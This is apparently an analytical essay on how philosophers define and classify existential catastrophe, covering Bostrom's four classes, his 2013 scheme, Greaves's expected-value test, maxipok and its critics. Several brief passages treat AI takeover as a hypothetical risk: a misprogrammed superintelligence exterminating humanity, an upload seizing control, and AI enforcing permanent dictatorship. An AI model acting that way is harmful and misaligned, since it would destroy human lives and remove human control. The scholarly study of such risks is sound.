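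Bad extinction is harder for Bostrom's definition to handle. Torres imagines that the first uploaded mind belongs to a religious extremist. It makes many copies of itself, which think much faster than humans and improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent. They keep the extremist's beliefs, exterminate humanity, colonize space and live happily. Because intelligent life from Earth has survived with its technological potential intact, the 2002 definition does not count the extermination of humanity as an existential disaster.

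The same difficulty affects Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device. He lists this as a bang, which is supposed to leave no intelligent life from Earth, but the superintelligence is intelligent, comes from Earth and is still running.

The 2013 wording largely solves the problem of the calculating device. Bostrom writes that intelligence may be necessary for humanity's potential but is not sufficient for it, and a solar system devoted to arithmetic is hardly a desirable future. The wording may also deal with the extremist uploads, depending on what their lives are like. If they are joyless or unconscious, their future is a dismally flawed one. If they flourish, Bostrom must either count the extermination as premature human extinction, though his broad definition of "humanity" seems to include the killers, or accept that it was not an existential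 catastrophe. The second option would be consistent, since he never claimed that only existential catastrophes are terrible, but most people would find it strange not to call the murder of the entire human species an existential catastrophe.

Torres proposed defining the threatened group as the current population, or any future population that "we care about". This gives the expected answer in both cases, since people would welcome the wise descendants and would not want the extremists to replace them. But it ties the definition to the preferences of people alive now, who may care about the wrong things. Torres adds in a note that the group could include beings whom people would care about if they knew of them, which corrects for ignorance but not for bad values. Bostrom's reference to what people have *reason* to value corrects for both, but is harder to determine.

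### Space and time on one axis

Torres (2015) argues in *A New Typology of Risks* that the enlarged grid also wrongly measures two different things on one axis. The personal, local and global levels concern how many people a disaster affects at one time, whereas the trans-generational level concerns how long its effects last. A survivable, heritable mutation affects one person at first but may affect many descendants. The bombing of Hiroshima was local, but its effects have lasted several generations. Torres was criticizing the 2008 version of the grid, but the 2013 version has the same fault.

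Torres would describe every disaster by its spatial scope, duration and intensity separately. Ageing would then count as global and terminal but limited to individual generations, because each person dies but the population survives. If rising seas covered the Maldives, the disaster would be local but permanent.

Bostrom answers part of the objection in his 2013 article. He defines a local risk as one that affects a region "or a distinct group", and a family that carries a mutation could be such a group. Torres's scheme still includes more information, since the 2013 grid cannot distinguish a local disaster that is over in a week from one that lasts for centuries. In both schemes, the core of the existential category is still disasters that affect everyone permanently and do the most severe kind of harm.

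Torres also complained that "permanent" appears twice, once in the idea of harm to all generations and again in the definition of terminal harm as death or a permanent reduction in the quality of life. But the repetition has some purpose, because harm can be permanent for individuals without being permanent for humanity. For example, a short-lived global tyranny could ruin the whole lives of the people under it but leave their grandchildren free.

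Torres first suggested reserving the term "existential risk" for extinction, but in the later essay saw reasons to include disasters that humanity would survive. A permanent worldwide tyranny could prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as extinction, and people would have no more chance to learn from it.

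## The four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Under Bostrom's definition, an existential disaster could leave Earth lifeless, or it could leave a rich civilization that has permanently lost most of its potential. Bostrom sorts these outcomes into four classes according to whether intelligent life from Earth survives and, if it does, whether it ever reaches posthumanity.

A bang is sudden extinction, whether through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, humans survive but have no remaining chance of reaching posthumanity. A shriek is a form of posthumanity that realizes only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only as a tiny fraction of what was possible.

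Shrieks and whimpers differ in when the loss occurs. If a single selfish upload takes over and rules forever, the result is a shriek, because the posthuman world is impoverished from the start. If posthumans slowly give up play, art and friendship because rivals without such interests grow faster, the result is a whimper.

The table gives every hazard in Bostrom's order.

| Class | Hazard | What would happen |
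|---|---|---|
| Bang | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere, or an arms race ends in war |
| Bang | Nuclear holocaust | An all-out war kills everyone, directly or through its after-effects |
| Bang | Simulation shutdown | People are living in a computer simulation, and it stops running |
| Bang | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind |
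| Bang | Genetically engineered biological agent | A virus with long latency and high mortality spreads worldwide |
| Bang | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | Self-copying robots escape by mistake |
| Bang | Something unforeseen | |
| Bang | Physics disasters | A particle accelerator triggers a breakdown of the vacuum, or makes a black hole that swallows the Earth |
| Bang | Naturally occurring disease | Travel, trade and crowded cities spread a deadly new infection |
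| Bang | Asteroid or comet impact | A body probably 3 to 10 km across hits the Earth |
| Bang | Runaway global warming | Warming reinforces itself, as it may have done on Venus |
| Crunch | Resource depletion or ecological destruction | Survivors of some other cataclysm lack the fuels and minerals to rebuild |
| Crunch | Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium | A stable order stops technological progress |
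| Crunch | "Dysgenic" pressures | Intellectually talented people have fewer children over a very long period |
| Crunch | Technological arrest | The transition to posthumanity proves too difficult |
| Crunch | Something unforeseen | |
| Shriek | Take-over by a transcending upload | One uploaded mind far outgrows everyone else and imposes its preferences |
| Shriek | Flawed superintelligence | A badly programmed machine takes over and pursues mistaken goals |
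| Shriek | Repressive totalitarian global regime | An intolerant government allows only a small part of what a posthuman world could contain |
| Shriek | Something unforeseen | |
| Whimper | Erosion of potential or core values by evolution | Competition favours beings that lack what people now value |
| Whimper | Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization | Aliens with better technology conquer or destroy a civilization that has spread through space |
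| Whimper | Something unforeseen | |

### Hazards that fit more than one class

The classes describe outcomes, but the hazards in the table are causes, and one cause can have several outcomes. Bostrom lists nuclear war as a bang, though he accepts that some people might survive it. If the survivors never regained modern technology, the war would have caused a crunch. Resource depletion leads to a crunch only in combination with another disaster. An industrial society that uses up its accessible coal can keep advancing if it finds other fuels, but it might be unable to recover after a war.

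Whether a bad world government causes a crunch or a shriek depends on when it takes hold. A regime that freezes technology before anyone becomes posthuman causes a crunch, while one that controls a posthuman world and forbids most of what is good in it causes a shriek. Vacuum breakdown is a bang if physicists on Earth set it off. If distant aliens set it off after humanity's descendants have settled many galaxies, Bostrom counts it as a whimper, because the destruction would take a long time to cross so large a civilization. He gives the same reason for calling a hostile alien conquest a whimper. His definition of a whimper, however, refers to a civilization that "evolves" in a bad direction, which is an odd way to describe conquest by an enemy.

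Superintelligence appears under both bangs and shrieks because a machine with faulty goals might exterminate humankind or might run a posthuman world badly. Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device is hard to classify because the machine would still exist after killing people.

In a footnote to the last crunch, Bostrom discusses a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and doubts whether this "could count as a whimper". He says the machine would have to be too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself, since otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. This condition makes sense only if he meant a crunch, because a whimper requires a posthuman civilization, which would not exist if such a limited machine held people back. "Whimper" is almost certainly a slip, but it appears in both the journal and the copy on Bostrom's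 website.

The footnote also affects how to apply the question about posthumanity, because in it Bostrom allows that a machine could be a form of posthumanity by itself. He elsewhere describes posthumans as beings "that we might one day be able to become", but under the footnote, posthumanity could arrive without any human becoming posthuman.

### A long delay as a shriek

Whether an outcome is a shriek depends on what "desirable" means, and Bostrom describes one meaning that would greatly enlarge the class. Many people now alive want to become posthuman, or at least not to die yet. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, a long delay would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would die before posthumanity arrived. Even a smooth transition in eighty years would count, unless people had learned to extend their lives or had widely adopted cryonics, the practice of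 freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

On this view, the disaster may already be under way. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, and says these deaths would be part of a potentially existential disaster. He leaves the underlying question about value open. The answer affects how cautious to be with a dangerous technology, as well as how to classify outcomes, because delaying the technology to make it safer could itself cause a shriek.

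### Outcomes that fit no class

If birth rates stayed slightly too low for thousands of years and humanity gradually died out without ever becoming posthuman, the extinction would fit none of the four classes. A bang has to be sudden, a crunch requires human life to continue, and shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility, but he leaves it off the list of bangs because he thinks it unlikely to cause a terminal disaster, not because it would be slow.

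A sudden loss that posthumans survive is also hard to classify. If a tyrant took over a flourishing posthuman society in a week and then ruled forever, the change would be too quick for a whimper. A shriek comes closest, but its definition includes nothing about a good period beforehand.

The four entries for something unforeseen do not solve this problem, because they cannot cover an outcome that meets none of the four definitions. They only make the list of hazards within each class complete by stipulation, since any unknown cause of a bang counts as an unforeseen bang, and likewise for the other classes.

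Technological arrest makes sense as a crunch only if the transition to posthumanity is possible but humanity never manages it. If the transition is impossible, humanity never had the potential that a crunch takes away. Even after centuries of failed attempts, people might be unable to tell whether the transition was possible.

### The classes of 2013

In his 2013 article, Bostrom dropped the four names and used technological maturity as the yardstick in place of posthumanity. The new classes correspond only roughly to the old ones:

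| 2013 class | What happens | Subclasses | Nearest 2002 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | Crunches |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization | Shrieks and the evolutionary whimper |
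| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin | None | The alien whimper |

In an unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its present capability and never regains it. Plateauing means progress levels off far below maturity, perhaps somewhat above today's level. Recurrent collapse is an endless cycle of ruin and recovery, which would be hard to sustain. If each round had even a 1 per cent chance of ending in maturity or extinction, the chance of still being in the cycle after 500 rounds would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

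Unconsummated realization means that a mature civilization never puts its technology to good use, as in Bostrom's example of a rich society of machines that have no conscious experience. Ephemeral realization begins well, but the way humanity reached maturity dooms it to decline.

The new standard changes how some cases are classified. Suppose people developed nearly every possible technology but chose never to enhance themselves. Under the 2002 scheme, their refusal would be a crunch if it was permanent. Under the 2013 scheme, they would have reached maturity, and their classification would depend on how well they used it. The 2013 scheme also covers slow extinction, since it does not require the end to be sudden, and the posthuman society that falls to a tyrant in a week, which it would class as subsequent ruination.

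Bostrom later classed the erosion of values through competition, his main example of a whimper in 2002, as a form of ephemeral realization. He reasons that humanity might reach maturity while permanently divided into rival factions, and that competition between them would then wear away what was valuable. The division is a flaw from the beginning, even though the damage comes later.

It could be very hard to tell ephemeral realization from subsequent ruination. Two civilizations might flourish for a million years and then decline, one because its original arrangements made decline inevitable and the other through bad luck. Bostrom separates the two categories on practical grounds, because people alive before maturity can influence how humanity reaches it. He thinks they can do nothing about later ruin except make a good start. He names hostile aliens, or whoever might be running a simulation,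 as the most likely sources of such ruin.

The 2013 scheme doesn't settle where superintelligence belongs. If unconscious machines killed everyone, the outcome would be a flawed realization if they went on to reach maturity and human extinction if they then broke down, though the victims' fate would be the same in both cases.

### Classifying by how a disaster happens

Both of Bostrom's schemes sort disasters by how they end. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, contrast such schemes with others that look at causes and processes. They prefer the second approach because it can show where to intervene. Someone trying to prevent a famine, for example, needs to know how food supplies fail, whether or not the survivors would eventually recover. This preference suits a review written for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International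 Science Council, though it is also unsurprising, since Sundaram and Mani work at the Cambridge centre that produced one of the main schemes of this kind.

Sundaram and Mani define existential risks as hazards that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. A drawback of this definition is that it would exclude most shrieks, because a permanent, technologically advanced tyranny might cause neither. It would also exclude crunches in which a stable society stops developing.

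Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), describe each scenario by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention or mitigation that allow it. In their asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the air, and the loss of sunlight ruins the global food system. Volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so ways of producing food without photosynthesis would help after all three. Bostrom's list doesn't show this connection. Nuclear war is the second bang and asteroid impact the tenth, and supervolcanoes are missing because he thought them too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster.

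Avin and colleagues also separate disasters that have the same outcome but need different precautions. A pandemic might start because governments neglected to monitor animal diseases, or because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen. Their scheme does not set priorities by itself. They note that an intervention relevant to several risks may still be less worthwhile than one aimed at a single risk, once probability, effectiveness and cost are considered.

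Their scheme is less useful for judging the long-term future. They define a critical system as one whose disruption could significantly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". Taken literally, this means a peaceful transition to posthumanity would count as a failure, whereas Bostrom would call it a crunch if humanity stayed in its current form for ever.

### Weaknesses that turn hazards into disasters

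Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, object that Bostrom's grid does not distinguish between the risks inside its existential cell. They accept his account of which outcomes to avoid but think that researchers have concentrated too much on single events that lead directly to them. They propose the formula

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

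A hazard is an external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent and nature of the contact between the two. The three factors have no agreed units, so the formula serves to organize causes. But it shows that a modest hazard can be very dangerous to a sufficiently fragile society. Sundaram and Mani cite work, which Mani co-wrote, on regions where shipping lanes and submarine cables cluster near volcanoes. An eruption there could disrupt systems the whole world relies on, even if it were much smaller than a super-eruption.

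Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities and exposures into four kinds. Ontological ones come from human nature or from humanity's place in space and time, such as the fact that everyone lives on one planet. Passive ones result from a failure to act, and active ones from insufficient or misdirected action. People create intentional ones on purpose, as a government would if it made its weapons harder to control in order to frighten a rival. Bostrom mentions this tactic only when discussing nanotechnology accidents, but it could make other hazards worse too.

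A policy that reduces one vulnerability can increase another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance. It might help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or could reveal the location of nuclear weapons that had been safe from attack. In Bostrom's terms, a measure against one bang could make a crunch, a shriek or another bang more likely.

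Sundaram and Mani describe a 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues that includes latent risks, which do no harm until something else goes wrong. Resource depletion is a good example. Bostrom lists it as a crunch because of what would happen after a collapse, but people are creating the danger now by using up the fuels that survivors would need.

### Decisive and accumulative disasters

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes disasters by how they unfold. What she calls the decisive view holds that an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence would be a sudden, overwhelming event caused by a superintelligence. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh argues that this view leaves out an accumulative path, in which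 smaller harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold, even though none would look existential on its own.

Bostrom's classes refer to how quickly the loss unfolds, since bangs are sudden and whimpers gradual. Kasirzadeh describes how quickly its causes build up, which can be different. An evolutionary whimper might take millions of years, but Bostrom thinks near-term choices could make it inevitable. It would still unfold slowly even if a single decision had settled it. Conversely, small failures might weaken a society for decades and then lead to a sudden bang.

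Ord could reply that even a gradual accumulation of harms has a point after which recovery is impossible, and that this point is the decisive moment. This would preserve his definition, but the moment might pass unnoticed, and the smaller harms before it would matter more to someone trying to prevent the disaster.

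## The expected-value view: how much of the future must be lost

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 definition. Ord does not mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like intelligent life from Earth. Neither definition specifies how much potential must be lost, or how to classify an event that will probably ruin the future but might not. Some philosophers, including Ord earlier on, have therefore used expected value instead of potential, calling an event existential if it greatly lowers the expected value of humanity's future.

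Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a short report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and prevents rebellion through mass surveillance. After thousands of years, ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, but the worst damage occurred when the regime took power, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

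Bostrom's definition does less well if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something that people should avoid for exactly the same reasons. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever people care about and want in the world. Under this definition, the takeover counts even if humanity still has a slight chance of escape.

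If humanity did escape, expected value would rise sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest the origin of life as a past example. They still recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term is adequate, because more people understand it.

### Greaves's test

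Greaves compared the possible definitions in a 2023 working paper that later appeared in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. Like Bostrom, she rejects definitions that cover only extinction.

One alternative is to count the value that an event actually destroys. People could then never be sure at the time whether an event was existential, since a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after ten years. Oddly, a good deed could also be an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born later, which could lead to a permanent world dictatorship a century afterwards. Greaves does not think this objection is decisive, because nobody could have foreseen the result or had any reason to prevent the deed. But anyone who wants to exclude such unpredictable effects is close to defining catastrophe by what people could expect.

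Greaves therefore measures the fall in expected value against what immediate, painless extinction would cost. An event is existential if

EV(now) − EV(event) > α × [EV(now) − EV(extinction)].

EV(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, and the other two terms are its expected value if the event occurs and if extinction occurs. The number α is a large fraction below one. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague.

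She applies this approach to a worldwide dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that a free future is worth 100, extinction 0 and permanent dictatorship 2. After the takeover, the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

If people had been confident of a free future, the takeover would reduce expected value by 97.02, compared with 100 for extinction. The takeover would be existential even if α, the share of expected value that must be lost, were 90 per cent, although the best possible future would still be worth 100.

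Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that later losing the hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe. With these numbers it would not be, because expected value would fall only from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third. Their claim holds if life under the dictatorship is worth almost nothing, since the chance of escape is then nearly all the remaining value.

The result also depends on how good humanity's prospects were beforehand. Suppose people thought there was a 95 per cent chance of imminent extinction and a 5 per cent chance of a free future, for an expected value of 5. If the same dictatorship took over and removed the danger of extinction, expected value would fall to 2.98, or by about 40 per cent, so the takeover would not be existential even if α were only 50 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore classify the same takeover differently because they disagreed about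 what would have happened without it.

Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, but acknowledges that this is false under some moral theories, such as those that prioritize preventing suffering far above increasing happiness. If extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as existential. People who hold such theories would need a different benchmark, though they might still want a word for permanent worldwide tyranny.

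### Evidence of a catastrophe and its cause

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which, like Bostrom's subjective ones, depend on the evidence someone has at the time. But she cannot simply compare people's expectations before and after an event, because extinction leaves nobody to expect anything and a dictatorship might forever hide that it is permanent.

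Greaves illustrates the problem with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and powerful AI makes it impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes that a resistance movement will succeed. If people then discovered the truth, the news would be terrible, but it seems wrong to call the discovery itself an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over.

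Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence gave a 10 per cent chance that the dictatorship was permanent. Using the earlier values, and assuming that the dictatorship would otherwise fall and leave a free future, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2 = 90.2. One way to assess the discovery is conditioning, which means working out what people should believe once they learn of it. Proof that the dictatorship was permanent would lower the expected value to about 2, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe.

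Greaves prefers imaging, which evaluates an event by what it would cause. Finding proof that a dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, just as a falling barometer does not cause a storm. Under imaging, the chance of permanence stays at 10 per cent and the expected value at 90.2, so the discovery is not existential. The calculation has to include the strange possibility that people find convincing but misleading proof about a dictatorship that could in fact fall. Greaves takes imaging from work on Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle in which choosing one option is evidence of a prize but does not cause it.

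Imaging gives the expected answer for the takeover only if the event is defined to include the dictatorship's permanence. The arrival of a permanent dictatorship reduces expected value to 2, whether or not anyone would know it was permanent. But if the event is only that some dictatorship takes over, and the evidence gives it a 10 per cent chance of lasting, expected value falls only to 90.2.

Greaves does not insist on her answer, because calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably not lead people to waste resources on preventing it. They could not make bad news about the dictatorship less likely without also making good news less likely.

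Greaves's approach has more trouble with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If people have known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, their evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value of the future. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence available beforehand. Another option is to use objective chances at the level of ordinary descriptions of the world, as when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. This would avoid the problem, but it requires deciding whether psychology, social science or another field determines the chances. Greaves finds this unhelpfully complicated, though she thinks others could reasonably prefer it.

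### Whether potential means anything else

Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. She argues for this partly by rejecting two other interpretations that Ord discusses in a note to *The Precipice*.

If potential meant the value of the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape would not reduce it, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might not reduce it, because a random quantum fluctuation could conceivably restore humanity atom by atom. Ignoring such remote possibilities would mean judging futures by their probability, which leads back to expected value.

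Potential might instead mean how well things would probably go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because people will not act well. Under this definition, a permanent dictatorship would hardly count as a disaster, because we would have to assume that the dictator would behave perfectly.

These arguments don't rule out every other interpretation. In ordinary speech, a gifted student who will probably waste her talent still has potential, and losing that talent would still be a serious loss. Similarly, a humanity that was likely to squander its future would have a low expected value from the start, but someone might still say that it had great potential. Greaves could reply that if an opportunity is unlikely to be used, preventing its loss matters less. That is true when comparing risks, but it doesn't settle what "potential"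 means.

### What the permanence condition adds

Greaves's preferred definition refers to the "permanent loss" of a large fraction of expected value. To explain why she includes permanence, she imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century and torments them all their lives. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal once the sadist dies. Expected value could fall as much as it would through extinction, yet the future after 2200 would be as good as it had been before.

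Greaves excludes such cases because they are unrealistic, and because she wants the term to focus attention on dangers that would lower welfare throughout the future. Something as bad as extinction, or worse, can therefore fall outside the category, so the term "existential" can't be used to rank disasters by how much they matter.

The permanence condition also has to concern expectations. Otherwise, an escape from the dictatorship would mean the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe, the problem Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out to avoid. Greaves suggests describing the takeover and escape as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

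### Maxipok

In 2013 Bostrom supported maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, with an estimate of what is at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth at least 100 million lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. But he called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral goals.

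Maxipok is easily confused with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom points out that a breakdown of the vacuum, triggered long ago in a remote galaxy, could destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever people do, so under maximin they should choose whatever brings the greatest benefit if the end is near, which would mean partying. Under maxipok, probability matters, so a policy that reduces the chance of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent is better, even though the worst case is unchanged.

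### Better and worse futures among the survivors

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the size of the future does not justify favouring existential risk reduction over the many other actions that may also affect humanity's long-term potential. He accepted that Bostrom had shown how important it is to maximize that potential.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, developed the point by separating the chance that humanity survives from the quality of the future if it does. He defines survival as avoiding extinction, permanent loss of control, and any other catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value. The expected value of the future is approximately the chance of survival multiplied by the average quality of surviving futures, where the best feasible future has a quality of 1. If the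 chance of survival is 80 per cent and average quality is 0.30, the expected value is 0.24. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. Raising average quality by 0.01 adds 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008, more than twice as much.

MacAskill is more pessimistic about quality and uses 0.10 to illustrate his view. With that figure, eliminating every risk to survival would add 0.02 to expected value, while making all surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.72. Fully achieving either is unrealistic, but the comparison shows how much room there is for improvement.

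MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, add that a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. They imagine that humanity is equally likely to be in a well-run world, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or a badly run one, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 0.01. The average quality of the two futures is 0.10. But if someone's efforts have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that this is the badly run world. The expected quality then drops to 0.019, so saving the world would be worth about a fifth of what the average suggests.

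These calculations don't account for how hard the improvements would be. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, and he claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is roughly as high a priority as ensuring survival. A single government or charity can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but better rules for governing space would probably require many countries to agree.

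How much the two priorities differ also depends on the definition of catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.001 of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. A permanent dictatorship worth 0.02 would count as survival, and preventing it would count as improving the quality of the future. On Greaves's definition, the dictatorship could easily be an existential catastrophe. If the expected value beforehand was 0.08, as MacAskill's figures imply, the dictatorship would destroy three-quarters of it, which is enough if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. Some of what MacAskill wants people to do besides reducing existential risk would therefore count as reducing it on Greaves's definition.

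Other cases don't depend on where one draws the line. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from terrorists with biological weapons from 1 per cent to zero. It would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, although its expected value is lower.

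### The defence of maxipok

Bostrom said the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad than if they vary continuously between the two. He thought many sufficiently good civilizations would converge toward the best course over time. If so, small differences at the start would fade, and the important question is whether humanity survives in good enough shape to start converging.

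Forethought doubts that such convergence is likely. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid arguments that could change his mind. The paper also considers whether value has an upper limit, so that most decent futures would come close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future could be. In that case, even a tiny chance of an extremely bad future might give human survival negative expected value, which would make this view a poor basis for maxipok.

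One could also defend a sharp division by claiming that the best uses of resources are worth a thousand times more than almost all other likely uses, so that a civilization either finds them or achieves almost nothing. Forethought is agnostic about this, but argues that different groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. The overall value would then depend on how much each group controlled, and could be anywhere from very bad to very good.

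Maxipok might also be right if only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Wars and changes in values might matter enormously for a few centuries and then have no further effect. Forethought replies that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can make exact copies of themselves and restore earlier versions. It considers some permanent settlement of values or institutions this century at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement about technology that does not yet exist, but even a modest chance of such a settlement would make its quality important.

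Readers defended maxipok in comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that a rule of thumb is neither true nor false and should be judged by how often following it leads to good decisions, compared with other rules. The commenter also suggested that most permanent settlements that prevent the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. Such settlements would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. This defence does not cover the world government that reduces the future's value by 5 per cent, but such cases weaken the case for maxipok less if they are rare.

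Another commenter argued that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent. This advantage is greatest for extinction, because every government can recognize it. Under maxipok, the rivals would still have to argue about values to decide whether a particular world regime was an acceptable future or a ruined one.

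## The critics' view: the definition assumes a contested ideal of progress

People who follow maxipok try above all to avoid existential disasters, so it matters which outcomes count as disasters. Several critics object that Bostrom built the category around a future that only some people want. Under his definition, a peaceful and fair society could count as an existential disaster because it never became posthuman, but the worst atrocities in history do not count.

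### A peaceful world that counts as a disaster

Technological arrest, the crunch in which people never become posthuman, could happen without anyone doing anything wrong. People might live in peace for thousands of generations without noticing a disaster. Bostrom reasoned that failing to develop a technological civilization is an existential disaster by definition, and that without technology "our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil".

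Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this consequence part of a wider criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which they revised in 2024. Both worked in the field they were criticizing, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They compare a nuclear war that soon kills everyone with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition covers both, and Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat them as morally equivalent. Bostrom did not say in 2002 that they were equally bad, but in 2013 he called stagnation "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

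Bostrom's remark about technology is true by definition, so it is not evidence that people need technology. Suppose humanity could either give up advanced technology forever, with a 99 per cent chance of a long, peaceful future, or develop it, with a 75 per cent chance of a good posthuman future and a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Maxipok requires choosing the technology, because Bostrom's definition counts even the peaceful future as an existential disaster. If the posthuman future is worth 1, the peaceful one v and extinction 0, the expected values are 0.75 for developing the technology and 0.99v for giving it up, so giving it up is better if v is above about 0.76. Bostrom would put v far lower, since he thinks mature technology could support vastly more and better lives. People who disagree with him about v can reject maxipok even if they accept all his probabilities.

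Bostrom's defenders can reply that a society without advanced technology might not last. Cremer and Kemp cite estimates that put the chance of natural hazards causing human extinction in a century at between 0 and 0.05 per cent. At the upper figure, the chance of surviving a million years would be 0.9995¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. But this argument doesn't apply to a society that stopped developing technology after it learned to deflect asteroids. Bostrom also thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and advised against letting crunches dominate people's thinking, so the disputed cases had little influence on his priorities in 2002.

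### Whose idea of the future

Cremer and Kemp call Bostrom's approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximize total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

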